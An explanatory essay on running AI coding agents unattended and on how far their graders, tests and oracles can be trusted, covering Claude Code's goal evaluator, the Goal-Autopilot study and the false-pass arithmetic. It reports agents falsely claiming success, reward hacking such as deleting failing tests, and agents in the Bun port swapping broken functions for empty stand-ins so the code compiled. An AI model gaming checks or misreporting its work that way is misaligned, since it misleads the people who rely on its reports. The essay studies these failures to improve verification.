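# Can AI agents safely run unattended when trust in them depends on their graders?

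## What it means to leave an agent unattended, and what a grader does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools over many steps. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs programs, and uses the output to pick its next action. Most programmers who use one still type a request, read the result, and type the next request. Some now give the agent a goal and leave it alone for hours or days. Is that safe when something other than a person must decide whether its work is right?

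Suppose a programmer has a login module whose tests are failing. She tells a coding agent to keep working until all the tests in one folder pass and the linter, a program that flags suspect code, finds nothing. Then she goes home. Overnight, the agent repeatedly edits the code, runs the tests and reads the failures. In the morning, the run has ended and her screen shows the goal as achieved. She can infer that the tests probably passed at some point in the night, but not yet that people can log in.

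*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, who works at Anthropic, set 16 copies of the company's model, Claude, to write a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can execute) without active human intervention. The agents took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to produce 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor. A news report, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, quotes him as saying that the program that checks the work in such a run must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

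### The basic terms

In an unattended run, no person watches or approves steps between start and finish, though someone may still review the result. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a study of how often agents falsely claim success, describes this condition as zero human turns, meaning that the agent gets its task and then no further message from anyone.

A grader is whatever decides whether the agent's work counts as done or good. It can be a test, a rule such as a limit on file size, a language model, or a person who looks at the work afterwards. A language model that grades is called a model judge, and it usually works from written criteria called a rubric. A gate is a check that must run and pass before the agent may go on or report success. A colleague who reads the login code on Friday is a grader but not a gate, because the agent did not have to wait for her on Tuesday night.

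In software testing, an oracle is the source of truth about correct behaviour that a grader consults. Carlini could use GCC, a long-established C compiler, as an oracle for the new compiler. Few projects have a finished equivalent to compare against, so somebody has to build the oracle. One of Deng's tasks was to write a counter that many threads of a program can safely increase at once. His oracle checked the source code for a locking mechanism, then tested the counter under heavy simultaneous use to see whether it lost any increments. It ignored the tests the agent had written.

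Graders make two kinds of error. A false pass is wrong work that the grader accepts, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong work it accepts. A false rejection is correct work that it rejects. Coverage, a separate property, is how much of what the person wanted is guaranteed when the work passes every check. If every test in the login folder is sound but none measures speed, a login page that takes a minute to load will still pass. A silent miss is a failed task that the agent reports as complete and that nothing flags. Reward hacking is getting a high score from a grader without doing what its author wanted to measure, for example by deleting a failing test.

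### Who is absent

People use "unattended" for several different absences, and the risks differ with each.

An agent is unattended in the mildest sense when no person approves each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks the user before any action her settings don't already allow, and an auto mode that approves such actions without asking her. A programmer can switch on auto mode and still watch the agent work, ready to interrupt.

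*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves every consequential action, from a human on the loop, who follows alerts or a dashboard and steps in on exceptions, and a human out of the loop. In the overnight run the programmer is out of the loop, so nobody is there to question a wrong claim of success. Deng measured how often such claims occur in 750 runs at real bug fixes from open-source projects. A control system that let agents finish without an executed check returned a wrong patch as finished work 253 times. Deng's own system, which requires a passed check first, did so 5 times with the same models and tasks. However, it solved none of the bugs within the ten-minute limit, and across the whole experiment 93 per cent of the failures it reported as failures came from an audit that rejected the plan before the agent had done anything.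 The results show how common false claims of success can be without a required check, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent subject to one gets useful work done.

A run that nobody watches can still be reviewed carefully the next morning, but that review can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) recounts asking an agent to study competing products and draft changes that would close the gaps. He read the research, barely looked at the code, and almost published changes that, on inspection, added a lot of complexity for little gain. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, collected similar worries from practitioners, some of whom observed that nightly runs can propose more changes than a team can read, until the team approves them without checking. These accounts are anecdotes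 and forum comments, though they are consistent with each other.

Published designs involve people more than talk of leaving agents unattended suggests. Macedo reviewed fifty loops in a public catalogue by hand and found that a person starts 78 per cent of them. Human approval is part of 36 per cent, mostly where an action is destructive or involves money, live systems or outsiders. These figures come from one author's reading of one catalogue, so they cannot show what programmers do in general.

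### One loop, step by step

Every agent already contains a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to call next, until it stops. InfoQ (2026) quotes Carlini as saying that, given a long problem, the model solves part of it and then waits for an answer, a clarification or approval. An unattended run therefore needs a second loop around the first to send the agent back to work. Macedo lists the parts of this second loop as a trigger, a goal, a phase of work, a verification, a stopping rule, and a memory on disk, since the model forgets everything between sessions.

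Claude Code's `/goal` command packages most of this, and Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the documentation for it, happens to use the overnight programmer's case as an example. She types:

`/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean`

The condition can be up to 4,000 characters long. It also serves as the first instruction, so Claude starts a turn of work at once. During the turn, Claude opens files, changes them, runs the tests and eventually stops. The command doesn't change the permission settings, so if the user forgot to switch on auto mode, Claude may spend the night waiting for permission to run the tests.

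At the end of the turn Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, a small and fast one (by default Haiku, on Anthropic's own service). This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- Not yet met: Claude starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
- Met: Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- Impossible: Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

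If a background job is still running when a turn ends, the evaluation waits. A run can also end without a verdict. Claude Code hands control back when Claude has answered the evaluator for several consecutive turns without using a tool, and it clears the goal when it hits an error that only a person can fix, such as an empty credit balance. To cap the run, the programmer adds a clause like "or stop after 20 turns", which the evaluator also judges from the conversation. Macedo advises giving the different endings different names (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted), so that a run that used up its budget isn't mistaken for a finished one.

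The evaluator reads only the condition and the conversation. It cannot run a command, open a file or call any other tool. When Claude runs the tests, the evaluator can read their output in the conversation, but it cannot check a bare statement from Claude that they pass. Anthropic therefore tells users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, to state the check ("`npm test` exits 0"), and to add any constraint that matters, such as leaving other test files unmodified. The evaluator cannot check these constraints independently either, so an edit to a test file affects the verdict only if the conversation shows the edit.

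A fresh model makes the evaluator's decision, but the agent under judgment supplies all the evidence. Osmani's two descriptions of the evaluator are therefore both correct, though they look inconsistent. A later version of Osmani's essay that named the practice presented it as a separation of maker and checker, in which the agent that wrote the code does not grade it. By August, Osmani was warning that the evaluator is not a reviewer, since it only looks in the transcript for the hard rules the user set and does not assess whether the work is good. A programmer who wants a check with its own access to the files can write a Stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs after every turn and that can run the tests itself.

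OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a `/goal` command, but the model doing the work marks its own goal complete. OpenAI's guide, *Using Goals in Codex*, requires the model to first compare the objective with concrete evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, and does not count a run that reaches its budget limit as complete. The guide describes no separate evaluator. The same `/goal` line can thus get different graders in two products.

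### How the practice came about

Programmers ran agents in loops before the tools had commands for it. Lulla and colleagues date the outer loop to July 2025, when the developer Geoffrey Huntley published a technique he named "Ralph Wiggum". In its purest form, it is one line of shell script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt to a coding agent. The agent starts each round with an empty memory and reads the previous round's progress from the files, which gets around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Osmani recalls that he and others tried such home-made loops largely on personal projects, where a failure did little harm.

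Toolmakers then adopted the technique. Claude Code added `/loop`, which repeats a prompt at intervals, in March 2026. Codex added goals with completion conditions in April, and Claude Code and others followed with `/goal` in May.

The term "loop engineering" dates from June. On June 2, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in an interview that he no longer prompted Claude and that his job was now to write loops. On June 7, the developer Peter Steinberger told his followers to stop prompting coding agents and design loops instead, in a post that had passed eight million views by mid-July. The same day, Osmani (2026) named the practice in *Loop Engineering* and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defined it more broadly, as agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met.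 That definition also covers an ordinary session in which a person directs every turn.

Lulla and colleagues record the objection that a loop is nothing new, just "a renamed cron job", cron being the old utility that starts programs on a timetable. A reply from the same discussion is that cron never had to start a worker whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. The researchers also searched 36,487 open-source projects for loops and confirmed them in 217, or 0.59 per cent, most of them automatic reviews of proposed changes. That count misses a good deal, because `/loop` and timetables on a programmer's own machine leave no trace in a public project. Still, it suggests that in the summer of 2026 loops were discussed more widely than they were visibly used.

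### Where graders act

The stopping rule in `/goal` is one of three places where graders are used, and the same tests can be used in all three.

During training, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The training procedure uses each score as a reward, adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader makes a mistake, the model can learn the wrong behaviour and carry it into every later job.

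Before release, developers run an agent on a fixed set of tasks and count how many results the grader accepts. A grading mistake at this stage misleads the people who decide whether the agent is fit for use. Testers try to keep these graders away from the agent. Lulla and colleagues have designed an experiment in which agents can run a project's existing tests while they work, but the researchers run the scoring tests only on the final patch.

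During a run, the grader evaluates one piece of work. A false pass ends the run with the work still wrong, and a false rejection makes the agent change work that was already right. Deng's gates operate at this stage, and he distinguishes them from feedback that shapes a model in training. Grading during a run is easy to confuse with grading in training or before release because all three may use the same kind of test. But a good score before release doesn't directly show whether the login tests are any good.

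The central claim about unattended agents is that people can trust an agent only as much as they trust its grader. Osmani calls a verifier you trust "the only reason you can walk away".

No reproducible check exists for goals of pure judgment, such as writing a novel worthy of a Nobel Prize. A loop with such a goal has no sound stopping condition. Macedo, who ranks checks from fixed tests down to human approval, therefore calls these goals "not loopable at all".

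## Turning a goal into a check a machine can run

Most goals people give agents are harder to check than passing a folder of tests but easier to check than writing a prize-winning novel. Before an agent can work on such a goal unattended, someone has to translate it into commands that a machine can run and that return yes or no. Deng calls this compiling the goal, by analogy with compiling source code.

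Suppose the programmer with the broken login module had typed only "fix the login". To turn that into checks, she first decides what a working login does: the right password opens the account, a wrong one doesn't, and the user stays logged in after reloading the page. For each requirement, she writes a small program that tests it and returns an exit code, a number that is zero if the test succeeded. She now has three commands that a machine can run. If it never occurs to her that the account should lock after ten wrong guesses, no command checks for that, which leaves a gap in coverage. She can fix a false pass by writing a better test, but she has to notice a gap in coverage before she can close it.

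### Five levels of check

Macedo ranks checks by rigour on what he calls a verification ladder:

1. A deterministic check gives the same answer every time. Examples are an assertion in the code, an exit code, or a comparison with a stored correct output.
2. A rule constrains the text of the work. Linters, required data formats and written policies belong here.
3. A field result is true but arrives late, like the outcome of a deployment or a customer's response.
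4. A model judge scores the work against a rubric.
5. A human checkpoint is a person's approval, which Macedo counts as supervision and not as verification.

Checks on levels 1 and 2 run immediately and without help, so he calls these levels the autonomous zone. On levels 4 and 5 an opinion replaces the check, and a model's opinion can change with the wording of its prompt. His main advice is never to report a level 4 verdict as confidently as a level 1 result, and to use one model to do the work and another to judge it.

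The ladder's levels overlap. Macedo lists tests on level 3 beside deployments, but a test suite that finishes in a minute and returns an exit code fits his description of level 1. The ladder also ranks checks by how conclusive they are, not by how useful they are. "The file `login.py` exists" is a level 1 check, but it reveals almost nothing about whether people can log in. Macedo's precaution of running each check on the broken version to see it fail, then on the repaired version to see it pass, helps a little, because a check that nobody has seen fail may be unable to fail.

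Macedo recorded the main check in each of the fifty loops he reviewed. Twenty-five rely on a deterministic check and ten on a rule, so 70 per cent stay in the autonomous zone. Of the rest, three wait for a field result, eleven (22 per cent of all the loops) rely on a model judge, and one relies on a person. Most of the eleven use a separate critic as the judge.

A loop with a clean check is easier to write up and publish, so these figures don't measure what share of people's goals could be turned into checks a machine can run. Macedo also didn't run any of the loops, so he has no evidence on how many of the deterministic checks covered what their authors wanted.

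### A plan made of gates

Goal-Autopilot, the system in Deng's preprint of June 2026, automates the translation. In a single call at the start, a language model compiles the goal into a sequence of states, each with a gate, and a one-line definition of done. For the thread-safe counter, a gate might start 32 threads together and check the final count. The model then reviews the plan and rewrites any state whose gate is a description instead of a command.

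After that, a scheduler starts a fresh copy of the agent at regular intervals, much as the Ralph Wiggum technique does. Each copy reads the saved plan, does one piece of work, runs the gate for that state and records the literal result. If the gate passes, the run moves to the next state. If it fails, the agent tries again, and if the gate still fails after a fixed number of retries, the run stops and records a failure.

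Deng proves that when such a run ends in "done", the goal really holds. Call the goal G, and let g₁ to gₙ be the conditions that the gates test for. The proof needs three assumptions:

- **Gate soundness:** if the check for a condition passes, that condition is true.
- **Floor enforcement:** a run can reach "done" only through checks that actually executed and passed. The agent cannot simply declare success.
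- **Plan coverage:** if g₁ to gₙ are all true, then G is true.

Suppose a run has ended in "done". Floor enforcement guarantees that every check on the way there ran and passed. Gate soundness then implies that g₁ to gₙ are all true, and plan coverage implies that G is true. Gate soundness allows false rejections because a check that wrongly fails can only stop or delay the run, not produce a false "done".

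The argument is short enough that few people would dispute it, and it is useful because it shows what has to be trusted, which does not include the agent's confidence. But the proof leaves open how much depends on each assumption. Deng treats gate soundness in one place as a quantity to measure and in another as a property of the code that unit tests can confirm. How much depends on soundness is determined by the wording of the condition. If g₁ is "this command returned zero", soundness is automatic and the conclusion depends entirely on plan coverage. If g₁ is "the counter is safe when many threads use it", soundness depends on the quality of a test, which testing the scheduler cannot establish.

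#### What happened in 3,150 runs

Deng compared Autopilot with two other control systems, Reflexion and StateFlow, on 70 tasks (20 small programming traps and 50 real bug fixes). Reflexion has the agent put its failures into words and try again. StateFlow moves the agent through a series of states, much as Autopilot does, but doesn't require an executed check at the end. Each system ran every task five times with each of three models, for a total of 1,050 runs per system. A separate oracle, which the agents never saw, checked whether the work was right.

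| | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of success | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| As a share of all runs | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| True claims of success | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| False claims as a share of all claims of success | 11% | 48% | 47% |

The last row is calculated from the counts above it. (The preprint's results table lists 85 true successes for Autopilot, but that would bring the total to 1,055 runs, and the success rates elsewhere in the paper give 80.) Deng's headline figure is 0.95 per cent, but a programmer who wakes up to the word "done" needs the 11 per cent, which is how often a report of "done" is wrong.

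Deng credits the gates with the improvement, reasoning that StateFlow is roughly Autopilot without them. But StateFlow also had no audit like the one that rejected most of Autopilot's plans before work began. A rejected plan can't lead to a false claim, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gates contributed by themselves.

The gates made no visible difference where models were already good at the task. In a smaller trial with two strong models and seven short tasks, the models wrote correct code unaided, and neither Autopilot nor ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent decides when to stop, made any false claims. On two of the first four tasks, Autopilot produced correct work but ran out of time before its final gate, so it did not report success. Even on the 20 traps of the large experiment, the difference between the false-claim rates of Autopilot (1.67 per cent) and StateFlow (3.33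 per cent) could be due to chance.

#### Plans that dropped requirements

The most useful failures in the study came from a weak model that wrote poor plans. One goal was to create a file called `hello.py` and a passing test for it, but the plan named the file `hellopy.py` and had no gate for the test. Another goal was a program that evaluates arithmetic safely and rejects attacks, but the plan was for a function that adds two integers. In three of seven tasks, the agent passed every gate in its plan and the run ended in "done", but the work was wrong. Floor enforcement worked in these runs, but the plans' gates did not cover what the goals required.

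Deng added the audit in response. A script of about sixty lines checks that every file name, test, and word such as "reject" in the goal also appears in the plan. A language model then reads the goal and plan side by side. With the audit on, all seven of the weak model's runs stalled, which eliminated its three false claims but also its two true successes. Deng concedes that the audit compares wording, so a plan could repeat the right words and still mean something else. The audit also can't check a requirement that the person never wrote down.

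All of this comes from one independent researcher who built the system, ran the comparison and wrote it up as a preprint. His first run scored the two rival systems as making false claims every time, because a rejected setting had kept the models from producing any output. He found the mistake and repeated all 2,100 runs. The proof holds without the experiment, but someone else should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its percentages.

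### Goals that arrive with an oracle

Autopilot had to create its gates from a one-sentence goal. For some goals, the correct answers are already available. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner describes the traditional arrangement, in which testers compare the results of the program under test with those of a trusted reference program.

Carlini's C compiler could be checked against GCC and against test suites that other people had written for compilers. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. The Linux kernel was harder because it is one huge task, and a failure didn't show which file had caused it. All 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. To solve this, Carlini used a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the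 new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it broke, the script switched some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and he kept adding tests as he saw new kinds of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a pipeline that tested each change against existing behaviour. The compiler eventually passed 99 per cent of most test suites. But even with every optimisation on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with all of them off, and its source code was worse than an expert would have written. Carlini had assigned separate agents to work on both problems. He attributes the remaining faults to the limits of the model, so we can't conclude from the project that weaker checks caused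 them.

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, had even more to check against. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, for about $165,000 at list prices. He wanted to get rid of a class of memory bugs, many of which the Rust compiler rejects. Bun's tests are in TypeScript and work regardless of which language Bun is written in, so the same tests, with more than a million assertions, could check both versions. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

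One stage of the port shows how a check can fail to capture the goal even in such a project. Sumner told the agents to get every part of the code to compile. Some of them replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile. He then had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Before merging the new code, he also confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that nothing was skipping them.

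Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days, so the port is evidence of what a good oracle makes possible, not of what agents do alone. He also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Some outside confirmation that the Rust version works came from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reported on his blog that in July he found signs of it running on millions of devices, although Bun had not yet put it in an ordinary release.

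A reference entry from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, distinguishes specified oracles, which come from a formal description of what a program should do, from derived oracles, which come from documentation or the behaviour of earlier versions. Bun's test suite worked as a derived oracle. This kind of oracle counts the old behaviour as correct, so a port that reproduces an old mistake will pass. It can only help with goals of the form "the same as before, but in Rust".

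#### Building the oracle first

In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026), the agent had to write its own standard. Joël Abenhaïm wanted his coding tool to keep generating an answer after the user closed its panel, and to pick up the stream when the panel reopened. This behaviour was new, so no test described it. The agent wrote a specification, then compared it with the source code over 14 rounds and made about 85 corrections to it. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code. Over 17 further rounds, new sessions of the same agent compared the code with the frozen text and made 116 corrections, until they found nothing to correct in two consecutive rounds.

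The change touched 189 files and cost $2,430, and Abenhaïm saw no bug in about thirty sessions of use. But he was studying his own product and had only skimmed the specification, so the procedure had no reliable way to catch a requirement missing from the specification. Two clean rounds are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a run of low defect counts doesn't mean the process is nearly finished. Round 15 found ten defects after rounds 10 to 14 had each found three or four.

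#### Verifier's law

These projects fit a broader claim about which tasks AI will master. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, as with a sudoku. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- people agree on what a good solution is
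- checking one solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the verdict closely tracks quality
- the check can rank solutions as well as accept or refuse them.

The last property and the ability to check in bulk matter mostly in training. For an overnight run, agreement and accuracy matter most, and the check must also be fast enough to serve as a gate. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by working in advance, for example by writing thorough test cases for a coding problem, which is what Carlini spent his time on.

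Wei's evidence for the law is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. But as he says, benchmarks become popular partly because they're easy to verify, so they're weak evidence about tasks that are hard to verify. He also sometimes underestimates how hard a task is to verify. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works, but a layperson who sees that photos load still can't tell whether strangers can read her private messages.

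### When every check passes and the work is still poor

Few gates are as sound as a proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by formal rules. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) used a proof assistant called Lean to test what such a gate doesn't check. ("Sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.) They gave Claude Code a textbook proof of a graduate-level theorem in geometry and asked for a version that Lean would accept. They wrote the theorem's statement themselves, using only definitions from mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, so that the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms.

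The agent needed nine active days to produce a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. An expert in Lean then spent a week reviewing it as a contribution to a library on which other mathematicians would have to build. The agent had introduced 62 definitions, and the reviewer judged only one of them properly done. Many were used in only one step of the proof. One just renamed the statement that a number is smaller than the dimension of a space, which kept Lean's automatic tools from recognising the statement.

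The theorem was true and its proof was valid, so the gate was right to pass the proof. Ilin and Nugent also wanted a reusable library, but Lean has no command to check whether a library is reusable.

They next turned the review into a checklist, and agents worked through it for two weeks. The agents did well on items with an obvious end point, such as renaming files or restating a particular theorem more generally. But they found almost no generalisations that the reviewer had not named, and the definitions did not noticeably improve. An agent asked to build a useful set of basic facts about cohomology, a central notion in the proof, added a fact whenever some later proof needed one, until the file had almost 800 lines. A human designer would have looked for a few general facts. Another loop shortened the code as long as everything still compiled. This removed real duplication, but it did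 not ensure that the library was well designed.

This is one project, and the reviewer is also an author of the paper, so another expert might have passed more than one definition in 62. The pattern in the repairs is stronger evidence than the count, because the same agents, working from the same review, succeeded on items with an explicit test for completion and struggled on those that required judgement about future use.

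### Why some goals resist

Software testers knew about this difficulty long before there were AI agents. For many programs, nobody has a practical way to tell what the right output would be. Testers call this the oracle problem, and Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed it in 2015. DevelopSense, a site about software testing, cites a partial solution from Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Nontestable Programs*. A tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that gives 4.2 has a bug. The site also warns that every oracle is fallible and that passing tests never prove a program correct.

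Weyuker's observation means that one can usually write checks that catch plainly bad work, even if none of them can recognise good work. The rest of the goal can't be turned into a check, for one of four reasons.

Some goals are matters of taste. People can recognise a graceful page or a natural definition, but they can't state a rule that would pick it out, and they may change their verdict a week later. A model judge with a rubric can give an answer in these cases, though it will sometimes be wrong.

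Some goals are hard to check because the results take a long time to appear. Wei's example is a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test for its effects on health. The Lean definitions partly share this problem, since their worth depends on proofs that nobody has written yet. An overnight run has to use something it can measure by morning, with no guarantee that this early measure predicts the later result.

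Economists and lawyers have studied the problem of unstated requirements in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing a reward for an AI system to writing a contract for a worker. The contract does not cover every situation, so the worker may meet its terms without doing what the employer meant. The ideal, as *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) explains, is a complete contingent contract, which would specify the right conduct for every possible circumstance, but attempts to write one become complex and strange.

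People manage with incomplete contracts because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. A builder hired to move a wall knows not to damage the neighbour's car, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into AI that fills gaps in a similar way, rather than relying on ever longer specifications. For a goal made of gates, this means that adding checks narrows the gap in coverage but is unlikely to close it, so the result still depends partly on how well the agent guesses what the checks leave out.

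Sometimes everyone can state what they want, but they want different things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count the designer, the user and other people the system affects among those whose values matter, and these people can disagree. The first of Wei's five properties is agreement about which solutions are good, and skill at testing can't create that agreement. An engineer who writes the check anyway settles the dispute in favour of one side, perhaps without knowing it exists.

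### A worked example: "make the onboarding page better"

A product manager at a small software company wants an agent to improve the onboarding page, which new customers see just after they sign up. She types "make the onboarding page better" and would like to go home. Suppose she tries to compile the goal first, and works down Macedo's ladder:

| Check | Level | Result on the present page |
|---|---|---|
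| A script can create an account from start to finish | 1 | Passes |
| The page loads within two seconds on a test connection | 1 | Fails: it takes three |
| An accessibility checker finds no errors | 2 | Fails: two fields have no label |
| The form has at most five fields | 2 | Fails: it has eight |
| More customers finish setting up within a week than with the old page | 3 | Needs a trial with real customers |
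| A model judge finds that the opening explains what the product does | 4 | Depends on the rubric |
| The company's designer prefers the new page to the old one | 5 | Needs the designer |

The right-hand column matters because "better" is a comparison. If she had written only the first check, the agent could have finished at once without changing anything. The three checks that fail today give it something to do, and the account script guards against breaking what already works. With all four, the agent can work overnight towards a faster page with labelled fields and a shorter form.

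The trial with customers comes closest to testing what she meant, but it takes weeks. She could let the agent publish versions of the page and track the results, but it would then be experimenting on real customers without supervision. The model judge can run overnight, but it can only assess the questions she has thought to put in the rubric.

The seven checks leave several gaps. Whether the page sounds like the company is a matter of taste, which the designer's preference covers only in part. She won't know for a year whether the customers who joined this week will still be paying then, and a higher completion rate might not predict it. She has also never written that the page must not hide the price or tick the newsletter box in advance, and either trick might raise the completion rate. She can now add a check for each, but not for tricks she hasn't thought of.

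The remaining problem is that people disagree about the page. The sales team wants customers' phone numbers, the support team wants a longer explanation so that fewer people write in, and the customers would like to skip the page. If the phone number is one of the three fields removed to meet the limit of five, setting that limit means deciding against the sales team, even though it looks like a technical rule. The product manager needs to settle this with the sales team before she starts the agent.

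## How a grader's mistakes become the agent's mistakes

If the login tests all pass overnight, the chance that the login works depends on both how often the tests accept wrong work and how often the agent produces it.

### The chance that accepted work is correct

Three numbers are enough to work it out:

- p is the share of the agent's attempts that are correct
- s is the share of correct work that the grader accepts
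- f is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong work that the grader accepts.

Take 1,000 attempts at jobs like the login repair, with p = 0.7, s = 0.95 and f = 0.10. The agent gets 700 right, and the grader accepts 665 of those. It also accepts 30 of the 300 wrong ones. In total 695 attempts pass, and 665 of them are correct, which is about 96 per cent. In general:

P(correct, given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

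The formula applies Bayes' theorem to grading. Its numerator counts work that is both correct and accepted, and its denominator counts all accepted work.

On a harder job, the same agent gets only 20 per cent of its attempts right. Out of 1,000 attempts, the same grader accepts 190 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. Only about 70 per cent of the accepted work is now correct, although the grader is as accurate as before.

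The formula is easier to use with odds. Before grading, the odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p. A pass multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 9.5 here. On the easier job, odds of 7 to 3 become about 22 to 1, and on the harder one, odds of 1 to 4 become about 2.4 to 1. A programmer who tests her grader on easy bugs and then leaves the agent alone with a hard one will therefore trust a pass too much.

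Reducing false passes would also help more than reducing rejections of correct work. On the easier job, eliminating those rejections would raise the 95.7 per cent only to 95.9, while halving the false-pass rate to 5 per cent would raise it to 97.8.

### Trying again until something passes

An unattended loop sends the agent back to work after a failed check, but repeated attempts may not make up for a mediocre grader.

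Suppose the agent learns nothing from one attempt at the harder job to the next. In the first round, the grader accepts 19 per cent of attempts correctly and 8 per cent wrongly, and rejects the other 73 per cent. The agent retries the rejected ones, and the grader again accepts 19 per cent of those correctly and 8 per cent wrongly. Because every round adds correct and wrong work in the same proportion, accepted work stays 70 per cent correct however long the loop runs.

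Retrying does change how often the run ends with something accepted:

| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 19% | 67% |
| Wrong work accepted | 8% | 28% |
| Nothing accepted | 73% | 4% |

Compared with a single attempt, ten attempts more than triple both the chance of a correct result and the chance that the programmer wakes up to wrong work marked as done. Most of the failures she would have known about are now marked as successes, some of them wrongly.

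Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, appear to have been the first to state this limit for language models. They had models write short Python functions from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's own tests as the grader, and much larger test suites for the same problems to judge whether solutions were actually correct. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the first set of tests but failed the second. For some of these models, even accepted solutions were correct less often than a single, unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

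Retrying can be worse than the simple formula implies, because tasks differ in difficulty. The agent finishes the easy ones early, so later rounds consist mostly of hard ones, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 87 per cent of attempts at easy tasks and 13 per cent at hard ones, 58 per cent of the tasks were easy, and the tests let through a quarter of the wrong solutions. With these values, a solution accepted on the first attempt is correct 84 per cent of the time. That falls to 58 per cent on the second attempt and 42 per cent on the third.

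The loop should therefore stop at some point, even if computing is free. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When they set the harm high enough, it was zero. False passes increased much more slowly with retries for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why. The models are old and the problems small, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a modern coding agent, but the ceiling will, because it follows from the arithmetic whenever f is above zero. A proof assistant like Lean doesn't have this ceiling because it accepts no invalid proofs, so retries only take more time.

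Later work has mostly made the limit more exact. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyzes the loss theoretically, as depending jointly on the grader's errors and on how well the model's attempts cover the good answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that picks at random among the attempts its grader accepts, and derives the chance that it submits a correct answer after any given number of attempts. With more attempts, that chance rises towards the same fraction, ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), but never exceeds it.

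Iyengar also shows that an average p can be misleading. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, in 27 per cent of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96 per cent of the problems. The actual figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

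An agent in a real loop usually reads the failed test before it tries again, so its attempts are not independent. This feedback can raise p, which raises the ceiling, but it can also raise f if the agent learns only how to satisfy the grader.

### Twenty steps in a row

A long run usually consists of many steps, each building on the ones before. Suppose a run has twenty steps, each with the same values as the easier job, and the agent moves on only when the grader accepts the current step. Each accepted step is correct with probability 0.957, so the chance that all twenty are correct is 0.957 to the power of 20, or about 41 per cent. Even with a grader that seemed good enough for one job, this run is more likely than not to contain an unnoticed mistake.

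| Correct attempts (p) | False-pass rate (f) | One accepted step is correct | All twenty are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% | 95.7% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 97.8% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 99.6% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.57% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 70.4% | 0.09% |

(s is 0.95 throughout.)

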